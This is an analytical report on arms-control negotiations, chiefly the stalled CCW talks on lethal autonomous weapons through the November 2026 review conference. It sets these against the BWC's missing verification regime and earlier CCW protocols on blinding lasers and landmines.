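The BWC may have achieved a good deal without any of these additions. Guthrie points out in CBW Events that biological weapons have spread less widely over the past half-century than many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. Nearly every country has joined. The ban has also kept up with technology better than the treaty's institutions have. It depends on purpose, so it covers even agents and toxins that scientists have yet to discover, and members have not needed to amend it for each new technique.

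It is hard to establish how much of this success is due to the treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme after joining, and Tucker's count of countries that held or sought biological weapons rose during the treaty's first 25 years. Some governments may have avoided these weapons because they are hard to control in battle. Without verification, outsiders cannot easily tell a country that complies from one that hides its programme well.

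Members have also found partial substitutes for much of the 2001 draft.

| What the draft protocol offered | What members had in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory yearly declarations | Confidence-building reports, which many members do not send |
| Random visits to declared sites | Peer reviews and similar exercises, if a government volunteers |
| Investigations of alleged use | A UN Secretary-General's mechanism, with a list of experts and laboratories to call on |
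| Investigations of suspect facilities | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| A committee on cooperation | A database, with the aid mechanism still under negotiation |

National measures fill some of the gaps. Article IV of the BWC obliges each party to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons, and UN Security Council resolution 1540 adds duties meant to keep the materials from terrorists. Police, laboratory licences and export controls are probably more useful against a criminal group or a careless company than the protocol's occasional visits would have been. But some countries have passed no specific law, and others lack the money to enforce theirs. CBW Events notes that routine international visits would have given governments a reason to keep their controls and declarations in order.

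National law is of little use when the government is the violator, because that government enforces it. The Secretary-General's mechanism can investigate an alleged attack, but not a laboratory suspected of developing weapons that have not been used. A state that suspected such a laboratory in 2026 could turn only to consultations or the Security Council, the same options the United States had over Sverdlovsk.

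## Why did autonomous weapons talks yield no treaty mandate from 2013 to September 2026?

When the parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, they had no agreed description of them. By September 2026 they had a description and a list of possible prohibitions and limits, but no authority to turn any of it into a treaty. A few military powers opposed binding rules, and because every text needed their consent, the proposals were weakened a little at nearly every stage. The BWC protocol, by contrast, collapsed within a few weeks of the American rejection.

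### Informal meetings and eleven principles

In 2013 the parties agreed only to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following spring. Its French chair would report on his own responsibility, so no government had to accept his conclusions. They held similar meetings in 2015 and 2016. It was already hard to say which weapons counted as autonomous. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the report of a 2014 Red Cross meeting listed defensive systems on ships and on land among the autonomous weapons already in use. Governments that owned such systems had an interest in a narrow definition.

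The 2016 review conference assigned the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would keep meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. France and Germany preferred a political declaration. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed treaty talks. Delegations kept presenting much the same options for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists them as a binding instrument, a non-binding one, a clearer account of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures.

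The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November. The first is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. Under the principles, humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and must act within a responsible chain of command. States should review new weapons for legality, assess risks during design, and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. They should also consider how the technology might help armies obey the law, avoid describing machines as if they were people, and avoid hindering peaceful technology. Another principle is that the CCW is an appropriate forum. The principle added in 2019 is that people and machines may interact in various ways, depending on the circumstances.

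None of the principles prohibited a weapon or required a particular degree of human control. Supporters of a treaty could use the list as a basis for one, while opponents could cite it as proof that existing law was enough.

### The failed push of 2021

Supporters of a treaty had aimed to secure a negotiating mandate at the review conference of December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) called the conference the deadline for a mandate, after which states should choose another forum. But the expert group finished its last session that month without agreeing on substantive recommendations, and the conference did not adopt a mandate either. Russia, India, Israel and the United States were among the states that opposed a treaty. The American delegation proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

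The parties gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022. Its mandate was to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, and it could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example (United Nations, 2022). Delegates could therefore discuss a treaty but had no authority to write one.

The next two reports contained little. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* reports that in July 2022 Russia had observers excluded from the final talks, and that states investing in autonomous weapons then removed everything useful from the draft. The campaigners were outside the room for much of this, so their account is more reliable on the result than on who caused it.

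In May 2023 fourteen parties submitted a complete draft protocol. Nine days later the group finished its report, again after ejecting observers at Russia's insistence. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the main conclusion that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36 called this circular because the law already forbids such use.

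That November the parties gave the group until the end of 2026 to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a declaration, and so served the same purpose as the word "possible" in the BWC mandates.

### The arguments against a treaty

The most common objection to a new treaty is that existing law is sufficient. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties apply to all weapons, so a commander who launches a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks the law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel have all argued that a new treaty would add little.

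Supporters of a treaty reply that these duties fall on people, and that governments disagree about how much a person has to know and decide when a machine makes the final choice. The law is fairly clear about a weapon that cannot recognise its targets, but much less clear about one that usually can, used in a place its commander last saw three hours ago. Human Rights Watch (2021) adds ethical, accountability and security grounds for a treaty. Accountability is the hardest of these for defenders of existing law to answer, because a court may struggle to hold a commander responsible for a machine's unforeseeable mistake.

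Another objection is that autonomous weapons can't be regulated until they are defined. In a 2017 working paper, Russia called the lack of working examples the main problem and warned that restrictions could spill over into civilian technology. India has called a binding instrument premature while states lack a shared understanding of these weapons. Russia's point about working examples has since weakened. Fortune (2021) cites a UN report that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in Libya. By 2025, according to figures in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, Russia itself had sent about 3,000 Veter drones to Ukraine that could detect and attack targets on their own. The worry about civilian technology is harder to dismiss, since a drone's targeting software may differ little from software that recognises objects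 for a factory or a car.

The opponents also expect benefits from autonomous weapons, some of them humanitarian. In a 2018 paper, the United States gave examples such as munitions that disarm themselves if they miss, and better information about where civilians are. It also argued that an army that sends a robot forward can wait before firing, because no soldier's life is at stake. Russia argued in 2019 that machines could reduce errors caused by an operator's physical or mental state. Israel has argued similarly about precision.

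Some of these benefits do not require a machine to choose whom to attack, and most proposals would still allow weapons that merely disarm themselves. But automated targeting could prove more accurate than a frightened 19-year-old soldier, in which case a blanket ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Greater accuracy would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person. Lawfare describes a 2018 report in which Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would contravene the Martens Clause, a passage in an 1899 treaty on the laws of war. Where no specific rule exists, the clause protects people by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

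Finally, governments fear that rivals would ignore the rules. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes states that want responsible limits on military AI but not limits that a less conscientious enemy could exploit. Compliance would be hard to check because a software change might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. Jamming in Ukraine has also made autonomy more useful, since a drone that can finish an attack alone does not need a radio link to its pilot.

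The military powers' fear of losing a war to rivals who break a treaty and use faster machines probably explains their opposition better than their legal arguments do. Treaty supporters can reply that armies already follow humanitarian law against enemies who break it. They can also reply that rivals will use autonomous weapons without a treaty too, so each side's restraint should be compared with an arms race rather than with safety. These replies are reasonable, but they would not reassure a general who expects to lose such a war. Better drafting can fix an unclear definition, but it can do little about this fear.

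### China and the changing American position

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban, but a very narrow one. It favoured prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a working paper that year, it described such weapons as having five features, including being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone with an off switch. In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

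China has been equally selective about voluntary commitments. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian research centre CIGI, China endorsed the declaration of a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague but not the 2024 Seoul declaration, which more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. At the third summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document.

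American governments of both parties have opposed a binding treaty, but they have differed a good deal over weaker measures. The first Trump administration stressed the humanitarian benefits of autonomy. The Biden administration offered the code of conduct in 2021, in 2023 issued a Pentagon directive on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, and in 2024 voted for a UN resolution on military AI. The second Trump administration voted against a similar resolution in 2025, saying it might lead to a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

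US policy was also changing at home. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts. In June President Trump ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days. When the expert group held its last session, the American delegation was negotiating over safeguards that its own government was reconsidering.

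### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, worked from a rolling text that he calls his "best guess" at the elements of a future instrument (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, 2025). After the August 2024 session, Varella wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* (2024) that the group could not be further from a meaningful outcome. But a year later Brazil spoke for 42 parties that wanted to begin negotiations based on the text, though they left open whether the result should be binding.

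The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts. The first describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. This description still applies if a person has set the kind of target in advance.

Delegates argued over single words in this description because each word decided which weapons a treaty might cover. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would exempt weapons designed to injure people or destroy objects. Delegates compromised by keeping the word and adding that a system capable of killing remains covered even when used for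 another purpose. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to require that the weapon identify targets as well as select them, so that it would not cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and others thought that selecting already included identifying and that the extra word could make the description too narrow.

The description leaves out software that recommends targets to a human who then gives the order. SIPRI notes that Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, and that some people think they raise the same legal and humanitarian problems.

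The core of the text takes a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The first tier would prohibit the use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including those that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. It would also prohibit using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Most of this repeats existing law, although the rule on anticipating effects is more specific about what a user must be able to do.

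The second tier holds most of the practical content. For weapons that remain legal, states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
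- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects;
- have a human assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.

Other parts of the text cover legal reviews, testing, training, biased data, and the investigation of incidents. It does not provide for international inspectors, so even a treaty that copied it would have relied on each government to check its own compliance.

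### Is human control already the law?

In the second tier, the limits serve a general rule requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair chose the phrase as a compromise. Some states wanted "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant human decision-making, while others thought the necessary human involvement depended on the situation. For example, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles over empty sea needs less supervision than a drone searching for fighters in a town.

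Most states accepted the phrase on human judgment and control in 2025 but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful ways of complying with the law but not requirements in themselves. India and Israel worried that the phrase might require control at every stage, from design onwards.

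The disagreement mattered even though the text was not binding. If existing law already requires control, a government that gives it up is breaking the law even if it never joins a treaty, whereas if control is only good practice, the government may choose another method. In December 2025 the chair moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on measures specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. This made the text easier for the United States to accept. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the draft still did not explicitly prohibit weapons that lack human control.

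### The final session

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep the working description and the prohibitions intact. On Thursday morning the chair circulated a revised report and explained his changes, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

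The largest change was the removal of a paragraph on making and transferring weapons. Under the December version, states were to "refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them when no longer needed. Without the paragraph, the elements would restrict what armies do with unlawful weapons but not who may build or sell them.

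The chair said he deleted the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded to them like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations states already had. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to deal with transfers. No state had to block the report over the paragraph, because the chair expected objections and removed it first.

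The rest of the discussion was friendly. South Korea said the group had reached its destination, and Canada and France said they could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it "a possible landing zone" but warned that further deletions could upset the balance. Russia welcomed the draft as a step in the right direction and asked for more "fine-tuning". The United States said the draft handled the two-tier approach well and was a good basis for further work. The US delegation described the remaining problems as technical questions about stating the law correctly for countries that belong to different treaties.

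Those technical questions took up most of the following day and night. On Friday evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th. Two diplomatic sources told Le Poidevin, a journalist in Geneva, that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries at the meeting supported.

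The Washington Post published a fuller account on 26 September, drawing on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. According to IANS's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on the final day, after the cameras were off and observers had left. They removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, and another that users take ethical considerations into account. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had.

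谭 (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on the same story, that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The article also says that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contained several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva. The United States had therefore accepted comparable safeguards for its own forces, at least until it finished revising the directive. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

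The Post relied on unnamed sources, and neither government answered its questions. But Human Rights Watch (2026) independently lists many of the same cuts and also names Russia and the United States. It adds that the final report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, and that the report covers only humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. The narrower scope leaves out human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons outside a war. The report still affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for complying with the law. Which government asked for which deletion is less clear from these accounts.

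### One safeguard in successive drafts

A safeguard on predictability disappeared from the rolling text, returned and disappeared again. An early version called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. This would have been hard to achieve for a weapon that relied on machine learning, because even the engineers who build such systems often cannot explain a particular decision.

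The line was gone by December 2025. The closest remaining provision was that users should be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A commander might meet this standard by sending a poorly understood drone into an empty desert for ten minutes, even if they couldn't explain anything it did there. In January, Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore the line.

Some of the language returned. On 3 September Armenia thanked the chair for keeping safeguards on reliability. The chair also said that one paragraph used terms some delegations did not recognise as part of humanitarian law, and that he had added an explanation of what those terms required. The report adopted two days later did not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

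The American point about legal accuracy is partly persuasive here, since "explainable" is an engineering term and no treaty on the law of war defines it. But the text could have presented explainability as good practice, since the second tier already contained many recommendations that went beyond existing law.

### A broader description, and a reluctant majority

Some late changes narrowed the text, but one may have broadened it. The final description drops "functionally integrated" and covers weapons and components "operating together". The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include much looser networks. The old wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of a weapon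 merely because it can help find a target, and states might then have to review its legality on that basis. The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing, which suggests that delegates agreed on the words without settling their meaning.

On the last afternoon, he also gave his own reading in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed. In his view, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that searches for a whole category of target and selects which objects to attack on its own, but it may not cover one that soldiers send against a particular formation they have identified.

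Türkiye then set out its terms for joining the consensus. It said that the elements created no new obligations and did not require constant human control, and that they should not restrict research or oblige anyone to share source code. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye makes and exports armed drones, so it had commercial as well as military reasons for caution. Its statement shows that Russia and the United States were not the only obstacles to a treaty, since Türkiye could still have objected if both had changed their minds.

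The consensus rule explains the weakness of the September report better than it explains the absence of a treaty among the major powers. Most delegations that spoke on the Thursday could accept the text, and a majority vote that day would probably have adopted it with its safeguards intact. The United States and Russia had leverage on Friday because the others did not want three years of work to end without a report. But as with the BWC protocol, no voting rule could have bound either country to a treaty against its will.

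A different rule would have allowed a treaty without those countries. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. Those 70 were enough to require a conference under Article 8, but not to adopt a protocol there. The expert group recommended only that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how to continue.

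## What happened when most states asked for a treaty in November 2026?

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's September report. Most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after an all-night session, they settled for two more years of drafting and left open whether the result would be binding.

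### Three proposed mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the subject, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold expected supporters of a treaty to press for a shorter deadline and the United States and Russia to resist negotiations altogether (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

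The United States offered its own plan on 4 November. It proposed a non-binding document that states could apply without waiting for ratifications and update as the technology changed. The group would meet for ten days a year, finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the review conference of 2031. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers.

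Support for a treaty was broad, but it shrank as the request became more specific. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which need not mean a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, and nine countries, including China, abstained. Løvold puts the number of countries that had signalled support for a treaty at 130. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Only about a dozen backed the one-year deadline.

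The CCW has 128 parties, so the first two figures must include countries outside it, and the third may too. If all 98 were parties, they made up just over three-quarters of the membership.

### A conference without an agenda

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session on Monday, Arete News reported that evening in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was about observers. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) explains that Russia's main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

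Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and the United Kingdom also criticised the conditions, so the United States and Russia did not act together on everything. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without agendas because of the same dispute. The treaty's meetings had already been shrinking. Reaching Critical Will reports that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate.

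The review conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. According to 日本時事新聞, it also could not formally review how the treaty and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of such a conference. It could still adopt a new mandate for the expert group, because states can take a decision without agreed rules if they all accept it.

The conference still debated autonomous weapons despite the blocked agenda. By Tuesday Pakistan was telling it that one decision would make or break the treaty's credibility. Russia's move may have affected other governments' expectations more than the debate. After the previous week's failures, they could not assume that Russia would mind if this conference failed too.

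### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Delegates bargained over the mandate behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafts and is the main source for the intermediate versions and their times. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026), a report for NPR, also say that the talks produced no commitment to binding rules. The Associated Press report confirms the word "elaborate" as well.

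| When | Wording under discussion | Who wanted the change | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | "Negotiate" a protocol, with a draft by 2028 | Schialer's starting text | Nothing |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives in square brackets | Apparently the United States and Russia | Nothing yet, but the main commitments were in dispute |
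| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear | Much of the prospect of new rules, which would come only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | Treaty supporters, as a concession | The certainty of a protocol |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Treaty supporters, as a concession | The presumption of a protocol |
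| About 2am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Probably treaty supporters, as a concession | Any assurance that part of it would bind |
| By 3:30am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Russia | The commitment to negotiate, and the mention of prohibitions |

The alternative wording on Thursday would have returned the group to its old task, since its 2023 mandate used the phrase "consider and formulate" (UNODA, 2025). Delegates were also arguing about what a protocol would do. A heavily qualified sentence now suggested that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law. Such a protocol would still have bound the states that joined, but mostly to duties they already had.

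The term "framework protocol" confused its negotiators. The CCW is already a framework with five protocols attached, and nobody seemed to know how a second framework would fit under it. The text soon went back to "protocol", before the substantive concessions began.

The presumption that the instrument would be a protocol mattered because a document under another name might not be legally binding. Even without it, treaty supporters could have argued that an instrument with "binding elements" had to be some kind of treaty. The 2am text removed the basis for that argument, but Russia still rejected the text.

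Treaty supporters seem to have made these concessions in an unfortunate order. Russia's head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that was true, dropping the word "protocol" could not satisfy Russia while the text still called for negotiations, and treaty supporters gave up the protocol without getting anything for it. Some delegates suspected that the claim was a tactic to make others concede. An offer to "elaborate a protocol" instead of negotiating one might have tested the claim, but it would probably have failed because Russia also opposed binding rules.

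A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. But the Assembly had specified a convention from the start, while the CCW mandate mentions only an instrument.

The other late deletion, which removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, may matter more. The Red Cross had told the conference in a working paper that the September elements did little more than confirm general principles of humanitarian law. It wanted negotiators to add prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Keeping the deleted words would have given both proposals an obvious place in the talks. Supporters can still raise them under the adopted text, but opponents can now answer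 that the conference considered those words and took them out.

### Who stood in the way

Most accounts blame Russia for the last changes. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) appeared on Friday afternoon, well before the final drafts. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) and the Guardian's report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), attribute the failure to Russian objections. Løvold's headline also names the United States, but his account of the final hours mentions only Russia's objections.

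Other accounts hold more countries responsible. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which reproduces a Swissinfo report, lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) adds Israel. The final document does not name any opponents, and a government that agreed with Russia had no need to say so at three in the morning. Türkiye, for example, had spoken against a binding instrument in September. Other governments might therefore have objected even if Russia had consented.

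### What the states adopted

According to 日本時事新聞, the expert group's new mandate is to draft an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. The conference also endorsed the September elements and added a full-time post to the treaty's support unit.

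Campaigners thought the extension lacked substance. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said they were "pushing the can down the road". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. Frederico Meyer, who represented Brazil in these talks and also chaired the BWC working group, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

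The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" because states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be viewed less favorably. António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal by the end of the year. The Swiss ministry and Nakamitsu had an interest in the conference producing a result, and the campaigners had an interest in it producing a treaty mandate.

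The wording of the new mandate gives some support to the hopeful reading. The group, which previously had three years to collect elements of an instrument, now has two years to write the instrument itself. It must also address the instrument's legal form, which it could avoid under its old mandate.

Løvold overstates the American result in concluding that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. The American plan would have declared the document non-binding and delayed the report until 2031. The adopted mandate keeps a protocol possible and sets the report for 2028, as Schialer had proposed. The United States did get its way on meeting time, which was set at ten days a year instead of fifteen.

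The pessimistic reading is more convincing about what happens next. The group must adopt its report by consensus, including any recommendation for a protocol, and the parties would then have to adopt the protocol by consensus too. A government that refused to "negotiate" in 2026 can object at either point and would lose nothing if the 2028 deadline were missed. The mandate could well lead to a finished text, but it does not make a binding one in the CCW much more likely unless one or more governments change their minds.

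### Why the majority did not refuse

States that supported a treaty had the same veto as Russia. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Any of the treaty's supporters could have done so on Saturday morning by objecting to the text. Their reasons for not objecting have to be partly inferred, because the published reactions come mostly from campaigners and officials.

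The most likely reason that the states wanting a treaty settled for less is that they had more to lose if there was no agreement. The group's old mandate ran only to the end of 2026, so without a decision the CCW would have had no talks on autonomous weapons, probably until the parties next met in late 2027. That was the default condition in Scharpf's sense, and it favoured the state that valued the talks least, which seems to have been Russia. The United States had asked for five more years of talks, so it probably valued them somewhat more, which may be why it accepted a mandate that left the legal form open.

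The weak mandate also preserved some things that supporters wanted. Through it, the conference endorsed the September elements, which had taken three years to agree, and the ten days of meetings were cheap, at an estimated $348,700. Some governments may also have worried about the CCW itself. Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the forum. The compromise fell short of a treaty mandate, but a conference with no agenda and no decision would have looked worse.

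Some governments also care more about who takes part than about legal form. In a 2024 statement, Japan argued that rules on autonomous weapons would work only if the states with advanced technology helped to make them, and it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. A government with that view would have seen little reason to block a compromise that kept the United States, Russia and China in the talks.

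Objecting to the 3:30 text would also have exposed a state to blame. If Austria had objected, for example, it would have ended the talks, and Russia could have said that it had been ready to agree.

The compromise also gave an argument to governments that don't want treaty talks elsewhere. For the next two years, they can point out that the CCW is already drafting an instrument, under a mandate that the treaty's supporters accepted.

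## When have consensus bodies tightened their rules?

Giving every state a veto is not enough to stop a treaty from changing. The CCW was easier to change between 1995 and 2003, when its parties used the same consensus rule to adopt two new protocols, rewrite an existing one and extend the treaty to civil wars. BWC members have agreed on milder measures by consensus, and another consensus body wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the compulsory inspections that the BWC lacks.

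### What the CCW added from 1995 to 2003

The idea of banning blinding lasers had little support at first. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four expert meetings to collect evidence, which Doswald-Beck (1996) describes from inside the organization in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. At one meeting, experts compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one.

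By January 1995, 25 countries at the talks preparing for the CCW's first review conference supported a protocol on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all. France and the United Kingdom accepted the principle but wanted to protect soldiers who accidentally blinded someone while using a laser for another purpose.

The American position changed within eight months. In spring 1995 a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. These products made the danger look real to governments that had ignored it. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Perry announced that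 his department prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) calls this the reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

The conference set aside only four half-days to negotiate the protocol and adopted it on 13 October 1995. According to a campaign memo by Stop Killer Robots (2014), states that had seemed likely to oppose the ban stayed silent.

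The states with the most at stake largely decided how strict the protocol on blinding lasers would be. A few of them settled the most disputed wording among themselves on 3 October and presented it as the only version possible, though many other governments wanted something stricter. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. An earlier draft also had a ban on production in square brackets, but the final text left it out. Accidental blinding remained legal. The United States gave up a weapon it could do without, and armies kept their lasers for range-finding and targeting, which Perry had called "absolutely vital".

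The weapons were already about to be manufactured and sold, so this was only roughly a pre-emptive ban, though campaigners often describe it as one.

Landmines, the main reason for the conference, took longer. Delegates failed to agree in Vienna in 1995 and needed two more sessions in Geneva before they adopted an amended protocol on 3 May 1996. It extended the rules on mines to civil wars. It also required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and those outside marked and guarded areas to self-destruct, though states could defer both requirements for up to nine years. Governments that wanted a complete ban then negotiated one outside the CCW.

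In December 2001 the parties to the CCW extended the rest of the treaty to civil wars. They met in Geneva, where the American delegation had brought the BWC review conference to a halt two weeks earlier. The same American administration accepted the CCW change and rejected the BWC one under similar consensus practices, most likely because the CCW change mostly applied familiar rules to more conflicts and did not let foreign inspectors into American laboratories.

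Two years later the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and abandoned ammunition. Parties must clear these from territory they control once the fighting ends, and parties that fired the weapons into territory they don't control must help clear them where feasible. Many of the other duties also apply only as far as is feasible, but the protocol is binding.

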